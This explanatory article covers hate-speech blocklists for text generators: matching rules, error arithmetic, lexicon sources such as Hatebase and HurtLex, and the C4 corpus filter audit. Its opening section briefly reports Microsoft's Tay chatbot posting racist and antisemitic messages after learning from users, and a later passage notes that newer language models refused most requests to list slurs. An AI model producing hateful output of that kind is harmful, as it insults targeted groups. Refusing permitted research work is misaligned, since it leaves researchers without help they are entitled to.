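# Large hate-speech blocklists for generative text systems: how they are built, scaled and audited

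## What a blocklist for generated text is and how its errors are counted

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns, called entries, that a text-generating system may not produce. Software compares each text with the list and, if it finds a match, stops the text, changes it or passes it to a person for review. Many sources call a blocklist a "blacklist", "word filter" or "keyword library". Some lists hold a few dozen entries that one programmer picked by hand, while a Chinese standard for generative AI calls for at least 10,000.

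A blocklist is a set of character strings that a program searches for in generated text, without any understanding of language. A classifier, by contrast, is a trained model that scores a whole passage for hate or toxicity. Blocklists are still used alongside classifiers largely because they cost little, are quick to change and are easy to inspect.

Blocklists also have a reputation as the minimum safeguard a developer should use. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) describe other bot-makers' disbelief that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, Veale (2024) thinks poorly of blocklists in general but concludes from Tay that no program that writes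 new text should run without one.

### Hate speech, slurs and profanity

Anyone who builds a blocklist against hate speech has to choose a definition of it, which determines which groups' slurs belong on the list. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. According to the same page, international human rights law has no universal definition. Researchers often use a narrower one. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, and their protected characteristics include age, disability and pregnancy.

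A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to such a group. Profanity is swearing and obscenity, which need not refer to any group. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a neutral or friendly sense. These categories only partly overlap, as the test sentences in *HateCheck* illustrate. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short English texts, most of them written from templates, and each harmless one was written as a near copy of a hateful one.

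| Test sentence, with slurs and groups replaced | Hateful? | Slur? | Profanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[Group] belong in a zoo." | yes | no | no |
| "You are just a [slur] to me." | yes | yes | no |
| "These [group] should shut the f*ck up once and for all." | yes | no | yes |
| "Sh*t, I forgot my keys." | no | no | yes |
| A speaker boasts of being the freshest [reclaimed slur] in the room. | no | reclaimed | no |
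| "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | no | same spelling only | no |

A list of only slurs correctly blocks the second sentence, wrongly blocks the last two, and misses the first and third. Adding swear words would catch the third but also block the complaint about the keys. The zoo sentence is harder to catch because the group's name is the only word that points to a target, and listing group names would block every sentence that mentions those groups, including friendly ones.

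Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. In 2020 and 2021, Röttger and colleagues ran their sentences through four classifiers, two they had trained and two commercial products. All four classified at least 98% of the harmless swearing correctly, but their accuracy on reclaimed slurs ranged from 18.5% to 39.5%. The classifiers had apparently learned that a swear word can be innocent, but for slurs they still relied on the word itself.

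How much reclaimed speech a blocklist would block depends on the word and the community. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, annotated by members of the affected communities. By majority vote, the annotators judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. A blocklist containing those slurs would block all 300 posts, so about 59% of its blocks would be of reclaimed speech. That share is not an estimate for the internet at large, because the posts came from existing research collections and a Twitter scrape, and the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, also flagged every reclaimed post, though it was designed for chatbot requests rather than free-standing posts.

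Reclamation is one of several uses of slurs that may be harmless. *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs* (Cepollaro and Zeman, 2020) also surveys reported speech, fiction, teaching and quotation, which theorists disagree about. Some hold that a slur insults even inside quotation marks. In experiments by Cepollaro and two colleagues, people found a speaker who reported someone else's slur less offensive than one who used it directly, but still somewhat offensive. Whether blocking a history lesson that quotes a slur counts as an error depends on the operator's policy, so the operator has to set that policy before any error rate means much.

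### Where a list can act

Veale separates "inner" regulation, which limits what a system can write, from "outer" regulation, which checks the finished text before anyone sees it. A blocklist can serve either purpose, and in current systems it can act at four points.

The earliest point at which developers can apply a blocklist is before training a language model, when they can delete every document that contains an entry from the training data. The theory is that a model will rarely produce words that hardly appear in that data. A much simpler program showed the limits of this approach. Darius Kazemi, an American artist and programmer, ran a Twitter bot called Two Headlines, which took one news headline and swapped in the subject of another. In a discussion that Autostraddle published in April 2016, he explained that he had expected to need hardly any filtering, because professional news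 sites do not print slurs in headlines. The bot produced no slurs, but it combined inoffensive headlines into ones Kazemi did not want to publish, about a male film star looking stunning in "her" red carpet dress, which some followers enjoyed as jokes about trans people.

Software can also apply a blocklist during decoding, the process in which a model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software can set the probability of a forbidden token to zero, so the model writes something else and no text has to be discarded afterwards. But a single slur may consist of several tokens, each of which also occurs in ordinary words, so banning one token can block far more than the slur. Long lists of phrases also need fast matching algorithms to avoid slowing generation.

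Checking finished output is simpler. The program searches the whole text and, if it finds a match, discards the text, masks the matched word, substitutes a fixed message or generates a new text. One bot that Veale describes recommended books using exaggerated similes. Its blocklist stopped a simile that used rape as a punchline, but the bot published another about being "as emotional as a woman", which is sexist but contains no word that a plausible blocklist would include.

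Chat products usually display text while the model is still generating it, so a reader may see three words of a four-word entry before the software can match it. The software can hold back the last few words until they can no longer be the start of an entry, which delays the display slightly. Alternatively, it can show each word immediately and retract the message when it finds a match, but the reader may already have glimpsed the text and is left with an unexplained gap.

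The same list can also check what users write. Schlesinger and colleagues mention chatbots that respond to a match in the user's message with a warning to drop the subject, which stops the conversation before the model has written anything.

### WordFilter and the problem of matching

Kazemi's own list, which began with an accident, shows how much depends on the matching rule. *The strange journey of Metaphor-a-Minute* (Kazemi, 2012) describes a bot that built metaphors from random dictionary words and, after three or four days, tweeted one containing a homophobic slur. Kazemi had wrongly assumed that the online dictionary supplying the words filtered them.

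Kazemi found a list of 458 "bad words" that he thought was designed for a children's chat room. It included "hacker" and "porn", which he was happy for the bot to use. He cut the list to about 30 entries and added around 15 of his own, keeping to words that denigrate particular groups of people. Some of these also had innocent meanings. One is both a misogynistic insult and the ordinary term for a female dog, and he blocked it because he did not want to argue on Twitter that a random metaphor about women had been about dogs. In the comments below the post, he conceded that a sentence condemning a slur would be acceptable. His program could not tell such a sentence from an insult without a person reading every tweet, so it blocked both.

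The following year Kazemi released the list as a small free program, WordFilter. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) gave his rule of thumb that his bots should not say anything he would not say himself. He deliberately left out common swear words because they did not bother him. As a result, WordFilter does not flag a sentence that attaches a vulgar noun to an entire ethnic group. By Veale's count, the list later held roughly 70 words, including milder terms such as "idiot" and "crazy" that can insult people with mental illness or disability.

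WordFilter uses substring matching: it blocks any text that contains the letters of an entry in sequence, even inside a longer word. Kazemi, writing as dariusk on the code-sharing site GitHub, adds in *wordfilter* that the matching ignores capitalisation. This is a simple case of normalisation, the conversion of text to a standard form before comparison. The documentation uses "zebra" as an example entry, which would block "zebra", "Zebras" and "zebrafish".

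Real blocklist entries can also match parts of harmless words. Veale lists "homology" and "Scunthorpe" among the words that WordFilter catches. "Homology" begins with "homo", a short form of "homosexual" that people use as an insult. Scunthorpe is a town in the north of England, and the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscenity. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented its residents from opening accounts for that reason, and programmers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

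Whole-word matching avoids false matches inside longer words. It counts an entry only when a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text stands on either side, so "Scunthorpe" passes. But it also misses a slur's plural, its other inflected forms and any new compound built on it, unless someone has entered each one separately. If "zebra" were an entry, "zebras" and "zebrafish" would both pass. Developers can reduce these errors with patterns that allow certain endings, or with a second list of permitted words, but both need maintenance. In a language like Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, software must first work out where the words begin and end, and it sometimes gets that wrong.

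A false negative is hateful text that the filter lets through, and a false positive is acceptable text that it blocks. Kazemi explains that he used substring matching because new slang constantly appears as compounds and he could not keep up with it. He was willing to lose "a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" to avoid false negatives.

Over-blocking is reasonable for a bot of this kind because it can discard one text and write another. Kazemi described doing this with Two Headlines, which used a different filter that compared the likely genders of the two names being swapped: "I throw away the joke and make a new one." Veale generalises the point to any system that can generate endless alternatives, since it can be over-zealous in filtering its own output. A platform that filters what other people write is in a weaker position to do so.

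The filter blocks "Pakistan" because its first four letters are a slur for South Asians. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this makes an entire country and its diaspora invisible in anything the bot writes. Discarding any one tweet does its author no harm, but these discards all affect the same people. A reader of the bot would not notice the error, because the blocked tweets never appear.

### Recall, precision and the rarity of hate

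Three measures describe how well a filter works, each with a different denominator. Recall is the share of all hateful texts that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of all acceptable texts that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked texts that are hateful.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the list blocks 0.1% of acceptable text. It doesn't mean that 99.9% of blocks are correct. The share of blocks that are correct is precision, which is calculated from the blocked text alone.

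Suppose a system writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are hateful and 999,900 are acceptable. A blocklist with 60% recall blocks 60 of the hateful outputs. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also blocks about 1,000 acceptable ones. Only 60 of the roughly 1,060 blocked outputs are hateful, so the blocklist's precision is about 6%.

Now the operator lengthens the list. Recall rises to 70%, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.3%.

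| Invented figures | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Hateful outputs caught, of 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Acceptable outputs blocked, of 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Precision | about 6% | about 2% |

The additional entries catch 10 more hateful outputs but wrongly block about 2,000 more acceptable ones, or about 200 for each additional hateful output caught. This ratio is easy to miss from the two rates alone, because recall rises by 10 percentage points and the false-positive rate by only 0.2.

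Rarity produces this result. Writing *h* for the share of outputs that are hateful:

precision = (recall × *h*) ÷ (recall × *h* + false-positive rate × (1 − *h*))

When *h* is one in 10,000, the second term in the divisor applies the false-positive rate to nearly everything the system writes, so even a low rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. If one output in ten were hateful and both of the shorter list's rates stayed the same, the list would catch 60,000 hateful outputs per million and wrongly block 900, giving a precision above 98%. To reach even 50% precision in the original stream, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006%, or 60 wrong blocks per million outputs.

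Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. In *HateCheck*, 68.8% of the sentences are hateful. Perspective, a Google classifier that scored comments for toxicity and one of the two commercial products tested, caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences in December 2020 and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the others, which gives a precision of about 79%. At the same two rates, the invented stream of a million outputs would produce about 90 correct blocks and more than 500,000 wrong ones. There would probably be fewer wrong blocks in practice, because Röttger and colleagues wrote their harmless sentences to resemble hate and most ordinary text does not. A false-positive rate therefore also depends on the texts used to measure it.

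Because hateful outputs are rare, recall is also hard to measure. A reviewer can estimate the shorter list's precision by reading a sample of the 1,060 outputs it blocked. But the 40 hateful outputs it missed are among the 998,940 it let through, about one in 25,000, so a reviewer could read for days without finding one.

### What a wrong block costs

Whether 2,000 additional mistakes are too many depends on what happens after a block. If the system automatically tries again, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one extra attempt per thousand outputs, which readers don't notice, so a precision of 6% is tolerable for a bot that makes random metaphors.

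Silent retries work only when the system is free to write about something else. Suppose a person asks a chatbot for the capital of Pakistan, and the chatbot checks its answers using WordFilter's entries and substring matching. The filter blocks the first answer because the country's name contains a blocked string. Any other good answer is likely to name the country too, so the retries end in a refusal or an answer that avoids the subject. The person doesn't get the information they asked for, and may reasonably suspect that the system treats the country itself as offensive.

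People who run into such a filter once tend to run into it again. VICE's *Life on the internet is hard when your last name is Butts* collects complaints from people whose surnames set off obscenity filters. One of them is Clark Aycock, whose employer's technicians had to write a special rule to stop the mail server from rejecting his messages as pornographic spam. An average over all users hides these repeated errors because most people's surnames never match anything. It also hides repeated errors for people whose dialect or reclaimed vocabulary overlaps with the list.

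Blocks do more harm when they are unexplained. Veale describes a bot that Twitter suspended after it composed a colour metaphor containing the words "redneck", "ass" and "weed". The notice cited the rules against hateful conduct and listed all the protected characteristics, but did not identify the offending word. A person who isn't told which word caused a block cannot rephrase the text or appeal effectively.

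If an operator shows users a refusal for every match, the longer list in the invented example leads to about 2,000 more refused requests and stops 10 more hateful outputs. Some operators would accept that, particularly if the 10 were very bad. Hardly anyone would object to the longer list if the system were free to choose its subject and silently tried again after each match.

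## Collecting the words: Hatebase, HurtLex and lists drafted by language models

Most of a blocklist's errors arise when people choose its words, before any software runs. WordFilter has roughly 70 words, few enough for one person to choose them all. Nobody can do that for several thousand words in a dozen languages, so people who build long lists start with words from dictionaries, volunteers or trained models and then correct the results.

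The choice of starting list matters because existing lists have little in common. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) merged nine well-known lists of offensive words for a study of English. The nine lists had 30,062 entries in total, and 21,263 remained after merging, about two and a half times as many as in the longest single list. A developer who uses only one of these lists therefore misses most of the entries in the others.

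### From scope to decision

The first step is to decide which groups the list should protect and whether it should also cover swearing. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) wanted only words that are derogatory towards a group, but they counted 12 kinds of group, including those defined by occupation, political affiliation and addiction. Under a narrower definition of hate speech, many of their entries would be ordinary insults.

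Seed words can come from dictionaries or from local knowledge. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023) describes *HateLexicon*, a collection of terms supplied by 13 paid annotators (three in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya). The annotators could use any source. Besides slurs, they supplied names of targeted groups and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts, such as the German word for a women's quota. These neutral words are useful for studying hate speech, but on a blocklist they would stop ordinary political discussion.

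The builder then expands the seeds with related words, inflected forms and alternative spellings. *SWSR* (2021) describes a Chinese lexicon of sexist language whose builders merged four existing lists, added common misspellings, and then added the five words most similar to each word they had collected. The finished lexicon had 3,016 terms. Because a word that resembles a slur may be harmless, expansion creates more work for reviewers.

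Reviewers should be native speakers, and preferably some should belong to the groups that the words insult. The *HateLexicon* annotators checked terms submitted by other annotators from their own country. Kenya had only two annotators, so each Kenyan term had one independent check.

Reviewers also label each word with its target, the region where people use it, its severity and its ambiguity. For *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021), three annotators divided 1,000 offensive expressions from Portuguese social media comments into those that are offensive in any context and those that are offensive only in some. Their agreement was 73% by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

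The next step is to test the list on ordinary text, because reviewers who have spent days reading slurs can forget that a word has another meaning. Franzese and colleagues counted 10,836 occurrences of "snowflake" and 37,265 of "swine" in an archive of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964. They did not separate the senses, but most of those articles were presumably about weather and pigs. A developer who ran a draft list over such an archive would find both words near the top of the matches and could deal with them before users encountered the problem.

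Last, the builder decides whether to block each word, flag it or drop it. IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators, suggests using word lists either to restrict content or to send it for human review. Flagging suits words that are hateful in only some sentences. In Liartis and colleagues' system, a language model takes each sentence containing a listed word, along with a description of the word's meanings, and classifies the use as derogatory or not.

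### Hatebase and its volunteers

Hatebase took its words from the public. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation that works to prevent mass atrocities, launched it in 2013 to monitor hate speech around the world. In *hate in every language we need your help* (2018), the project asked native speakers to volunteer as little as an hour of their time. By then Hatebase had more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages and over 650,000 recorded uses of them.

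That is an average of about 12 terms per language, far too few for a blocklist in most of them. Later figures are higher. Hatebase's *The Platform* gives its coverage as more than 95 languages and 175 countries, and Franzese and colleagues took 2,589 entries from the site in 2025. But *SWSR* had found only 29 Chinese terms there to use in its lexicon, so the number of languages is a poor guide to how well a list covers any one of them.

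Contributors did not need to be experts, according to an interview with the project's coordinator, Raashi Saxena, in the Internet Health Report (2022). They also rated how offensive each term was. Volunteers can notice a new local insult years before a dictionary editor does, but their ratings depend on who contributes. Veale points out that Hatebase gave a derogatory word for Germans the same severity as "Nazi". A developer who blocked everything above a certain severity would have treated the two alike.

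Veale nevertheless values the indexing of words by place and severity, because it lets a developer allow a word in one region and block it in another. The index is only useful if the software has information about which region's norms apply, and a chatbot answering an anonymous user often lacks it.

*Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), a survey of detection methods, calls Hatebase the most popular lexicon in the field. It also cites a 2017 study in which people judged only a small percentage of the texts matched by a lexicon to be hate speech. Evidently, a list can contain well-chosen slurs and still lack high precision.

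Hatebase's managers retired the project in 2022 to concentrate on other work. According to the farewell notice, they deleted its user data and stopped supporting the API that other programs used to fetch its terms. The site stayed online as an archive, so researchers can still copy the words, as Franzese and colleagues did in 2025, but volunteers have not updated the list since 2022.

### HurtLex: one Italian list in 53 languages

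HurtLex needed far fewer people because its makers translated one expert's work. In 2016 the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled a list of "words to hurt" for an Italian Chamber of Deputies committee on intolerance and hate. Bassignana, Basile and Patti converted it into a database of 1,072 distinct base words in *Hurtlex* (2018).

De Mauro's 17 categories include ethnic slurs, disabilities, occupations, animals, plants, crime and the seven deadly sins. General derogatory words are the largest category, at about 27% of the list. Ethnic slurs make up less than 4%, and words related to homosexuality less than 3%. De Mauro deliberately included neutral words that people can turn into insults, so HurtLex covers far more than hate speech.

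Translating such a list automatically is risky because many of its words have several senses. The Italian word for fennel is also a slur for a gay man and the name of a Rome metro station. If a program translated all three senses, it would add the names of a vegetable and a metro station to the lists in other languages. Bassignana and colleagues looked up every sense in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, and labelled each one by hand before translating it.

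The team found the labelling harder than expected. With three labels (offensive, neutral and not offensive), two experts agreed on 87.6% of a sample of 200 senses. The team then split "neutral" in two, to distinguish words that insult only as metaphors from words with a bad connotation, such as "criminal". With four labels, two other experts agreed on only 61% of the senses. They disagreed most often about whether a sense was unrelated to insults or could be used as a metaphorical insult.

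The team discarded the senses labelled "not offensive", translated the rest into 53 languages and sorted the translations into two levels. The conservative level contains only translations of offensive senses. The inclusive level adds metaphors and bad connotations. In the Bulgarian version, for example, the word for pumpkin is at the inclusive level because it is also a rude word for a person's head. Only the conservative level is a plausible starting point for a blocklist. Native speakers have found many errors in the translations.

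| HurtLex version | Entries before checking | Entries that passed | Test they passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3,015 | 2,231 (74%) | a correct Czech word |
| Greek | 3,114 | 737 (24%) | offensive, by unanimous vote |
| Bulgarian | 2,865 | 817 (29%) | clearly offensive, in unfinished work |

The Czech figure comes from *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), where a native speaker checked only whether each entry was a real word. This was the most lenient of the three tests, and about a quarter of the entries failed it.

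Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the Greek version of HurtLex in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*. They removed 384 foreign words, about 194 meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and harmless words such as "mozzarella". Four annotators then judged the remaining entries, and the team kept only those that all four found offensive. They marked 289 of these 737 entries as offensive only in context, including the Greek word for "plant", which can also mean "nerd".

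Stamou and colleagues report that their annotators were women aged 20 to 60 with a middle to high level of education, none of them from a marginalised group. Their unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence of how Roma or gay Greeks, for example, hear these words. Requiring unanimity keeps harmless words off the list, but it would also exclude a slur that just one annotator didn't recognise.

In *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, Osenova (2024) found that the Bulgarian version of HurtLex contained "apple parquet", "tomahawk business" and the phrase "with the exception of". A blocklist with that last phrase in it would block a great deal of formal prose. Removing duplicates, spelling variants and other unwanted entries left 1,370 words, of which Osenova had marked 817 as ready. She labelled the doubtful ones and kept them in the database, since almost any word can offend in some context.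 Her examples include "smart" and "professor", which Bulgarians can use sarcastically.

Besides mistranslations, Stamou and colleagues removed 298 inflected forms of words already on the Greek list, because a dictionary needs only one form of each. A blocklist that matches whole words needs the other forms too, so a developer would have to put them back.

HurtLex has been more useful in the job it was designed for. In a 2018 competition to detect misogynistic tweets, a University of Turin team gave a classifier the HurtLex categories that appeared in each tweet, and the classifier came first on the main task in both English and Spanish. A classifier can learn during training to give little weight to an unreliable category, whereas a blocklist treats every entry as equal grounds for stopping a text.

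Bassignana and colleagues tested HurtLex on 6,008 Italian tweets about immigrants and minorities. Words from the crime category appeared in 45% of the tweets, and ethnic slurs in 7%. The Italian words for "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" became relatively rarer as the tweets became more hateful or aggressive. Blocking them would have removed much of the conversation about immigration without singling out the most hateful or aggressive tweets.

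### Lists that models expand, draft or sort

Automatic expansion lengthens a list without translating it. In 2018 Michael Wiegand and three colleagues published a method that starts with a small lexicon of words people have labelled as abusive or not. A program describes each word by measurable features, learns which features go with abuse, and then classifies unlabelled words. Franzese and colleagues count 8,478 entries in the resulting resource, the largest of the nine lists they merged. Such a program can only extend the pattern in its examples, so it can easily miss an insult unlike any of them.

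Large language models are trained on far more slang than any annotator has read, but they are unreliable when asked to produce a list from scratch. In *You get it through lexicography* (2025), Abdelzaher and Tóth obtained about 250 English headwords from OpenAI models, and 92% of them occurred in a large web corpus. A word's presence in a corpus shows that it exists, which is a weaker test than a native speaker's judgement that it is offensive. The newer models also refused most requests, which may leave gaps in the list where the language is worst.

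Other projects use a model to sort words that people have already collected. Liartis and colleagues began with terms that Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, labels as derogatory, offensive or similar. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 removed the English and French terms that are not inherently derogatory towards a group and assigned the rest to target groups. Human experts did both tasks for the Greek terms.

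| Language | Terms from Wiktionary | Terms kept | Who filtered | Human check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,310 | 3,904 (35%) | model, supervised by people | 10% sample |
| French | 3,749 | 1,644 (44%) | model, supervised by people | 10% sample |
| Greek | 965 | 288 (30%) | people | every entry |

Two legal professionals who work on hate speech checked an English sample of the model's work. They found it satisfactory in more than 90% of cases, and most of the rest needed only small corrections. If the sample was typical, fewer than 400 of the 3,904 entries need any change. The model did much better than HurtLex's translations, although the Wiktionary terms were already in the right language and volunteers had marked them as offensive.

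This kind of check is better at finding harmless words on a list than slurs that were wrongly rejected. To find those slurs, someone also has to read a sample of the rejected terms, of which there are more than 7,000 in English. Experts in hate-speech law also may not know how a community uses a word about itself.

Franzese and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how unstable a model's choices can be. They were looking for words that once had only an innocent meaning and have since acquired a hateful one, or the reverse. Filtering their 21,263 entries by dictionary labels and frequency left 2,503 candidates. They then used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to check whether each word had both an offensive and an inoffensive sense, giving it the definitions but not the word. The model kept 522 words with plain instructions and 2,427 when the researchers added two worked examples and quotations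 from Wiktionary.

In the next stage, two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, judged the 522 words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in that of a modern one. Words whose two verdicts differed became candidates. Each model repeated the exercise ten times. On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selected words, and runs of different models shared about 5%.

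The researchers pooled each model's ten runs, kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools, and removed four by hand, leaving 19. All five words they had chosen in advance as controls survived, which they took as a sign that the method works. One of the five, "snowflake", is weak evidence because the instructions for the historical role gave it as an example of an inoffensive word. Pooling and human review made the output usable, but the final list is tiny, and detecting a change of meaning is harder than recognising an established slur.

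### Labels that preserve doubt

A plain list records only that somebody once thought each word should be on it. Reviewers can use labels to record their doubts about particular words, so that later users don't have to treat every word the same way.

In *Negative words can be harmful*, Zhou proposes *ToxicTrig*, a free software package, as a replacement for a popular public list of "dirty" words that treats "queer" simply as toxic. ToxicTrig sorts words into three categories. The first holds harmless names for minority groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", that often appear in hateful sentences. The second holds words for minorities that may be offensive depending on the speaker and context, including reclaimed slurs. The third holds possibly offensive words that don't refer to an identity, mostly swear words.

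Harmless identity words should never block a text by themselves, but developers can use them to test a filter by writing friendly sentences that contain them and checking whether any are blocked. Compiling even these words takes care. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) found that some earlier lists counted "nurse" as a word for women and included "cow" and "bull" as gender terms. They had language models draft new lists for groups defined by gender, age and religion.

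Severity is another common label, and builders usually set it by averaging several people's ratings. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, published a list of more than 1,600 English profanities and their variants. Five workers rated each one from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe), and the company published the mean score and rounded it to assign a verbal label.

An average depends less on one person's judgment than a single volunteer's rating does, but it hides disagreement. Suppose the five workers rate one word 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and another 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both words average 1.8 and are labelled "strong". A developer who blocks only "severe" words would let both through, although two of the five workers gave the second word the highest rating. Those two may be the only raters the word insults. Publishing the spread of ratings alongside the mean would show the difference.

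Veale suggests surveys by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, as another source of severity data. Ofcom asks viewers how acceptable they find particular words at different times of day and separates general swearing from discriminatory language. These surveys depend less than Hatebase on who volunteers, but viewers who tolerate a word on late-night television may not tolerate it from a chatbot that produces it unprompted.

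### How 1,500 words become 10,200 entries

People often describe a blocklist by its length, which depends heavily on how its builder counts. Take an invented list of 1,500 base words. Each has four inflected forms, and the builder enters an average of 1.7 spellings of each form:

1,500 × 4 × 1.7 = 10,200 entries

A second builder collects 6,000 base words and enters one form of each, again with an average of 1.7 spellings per form. This list also has 10,200 entries, but it covers four times as many different insults as the first.

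| Invented figures | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Base words | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Inflected forms of each | 4 | 1 |
| Average spellings of each form | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Entries | 10,200 | 10,200 |

A list of 6,000 words is not automatically better or worse than a list of 1,500 words with extra forms. The extra forms are useful with whole-word matching, but many of them do nothing with substring matching. If the 1,500 words are ones people actually use, that list may catch more hate than 6,000 words padded with archaic insults.

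Real lists also shrink when you count only base words. Franzese and colleagues had 21,263 merged entries and kept 6,696 after removing plurals, words of fewer than four letters and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry. Surge AI records the standard form of each variant, which makes base words easier to count.

The multiplier also depends on the language. Greek words have many inflected forms, so a builder can get 10,000 or more keywords from a modest vocabulary. Chinese words hardly inflect, so a Chinese list of 10,000 keywords has to consist of different words, phrases and variant spellings.

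## An autocomplete list used to clean training data: LDNOOBW and the C4 corpus

The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" (LDNOOBW) is one of the best-known blocklists in AI, though it has only 403 English entries and was written for another purpose. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, published it in 2012. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company used it to filter its recommendations and search autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the same origin, citing a 2021 Wired report by Tom Simonite.

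Shutterstock's staff chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" By that test, "sex" is a reasonable entry. Suppressing the suggestion barely inconveniences customers, who can still finish typing the word if they want such pictures. The staff admitted that their choices were subjective and invited the public to add words in 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon.

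The list is a poor match for hate speech. Sightengine, a company that sells content moderation, describes the English entries as mainly sexual, with almost none related to hate. It also objects to the inclusion of "barely legal", a phrase with innocent uses. The list does include a few slurs, among them a homophobic one and a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) compares the 403 entries with a 958-word list that supposedly contains the words Google bans. Combined, the two lists have only 965 different words, so nearly all of Shutterstock's entries are also on the longer list, probably because one borrowed from the other.

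### One listed word removes the whole page

In 2019 a team at Google built a large corpus of clean English to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how they filtered the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The resulting Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, was about 750 gigabytes.

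To exclude offensive language, C4's filter removed any page that contained a word on LDNOOBW. It treated a medical article that used a listed word once the same as a pornographic page that used it fifty times, and removed both.

The rule was one of several for cleaning the data. The team also deleted pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. They grouped offensive language with code and placeholder text as material unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying, such as translation and summarisation, and did not present the list as a way to protect any group of people.

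The list removed under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, measured in tokens. Dodge and colleagues report that C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, and would have had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without the list. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, while surviving pages averaged about 430.

Long pages are at a disadvantage under a one-word rule. If every word on a page had the same independent chance *p* of being on the list, then for a page of *n* words:

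probability of removal = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 10,000-word page has a 63% chance. These estimates are rough because real swear words cluster, but they may explain why a novel or a long court judgment is much more likely to be removed than a short product description written in equally polite English.

### What the audit found in the removed pages

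Google had released the programs for building C4 but not the text, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues published a copy of the corpus and a second version built with every filter except the blocklist. The blocklist had removed any page that appeared in the second version but not in C4, so the team could study the removed pages directly.

They drew 100,000 of these pages at random, represented each by its most characteristic words, and used a clustering program to sort them into 50 groups of similar pages. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

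The 31% is approximate, because a sexual page could end up in a group about something else. The other 69% included some groups that contained hate speech. The team did not estimate what share of the removed pages was offensive, so the filter's precision is unknown.

The next test was whether pages that mention particular groups of people were more likely to disappear. The team searched for 22 sets of identity words, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each set and removal:

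PMI = log [P(word and removal) ÷ (P(word) × P(removal))]

The result is zero if pages with the word are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored highest, above words for races and ethnic groups.

Pornography accounts for part of this. When the team read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the filter was meant to catch. The rest included pages about same-sex marriage and relationships. With so few pages, either percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

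### Whose English disappeared

The audit's most widely relevant finding concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar and vocabulary. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page's text because they thought inferring the author's identity was infeasible and ethically questionable.

They used a statistical model for this that Su Lin Blodgett and two colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett's team trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with US census data on race and ethnicity, so it learned which words are typical of which populations. The model gives four probabilities for each web page, and the auditors assigned the page to the most probable category.

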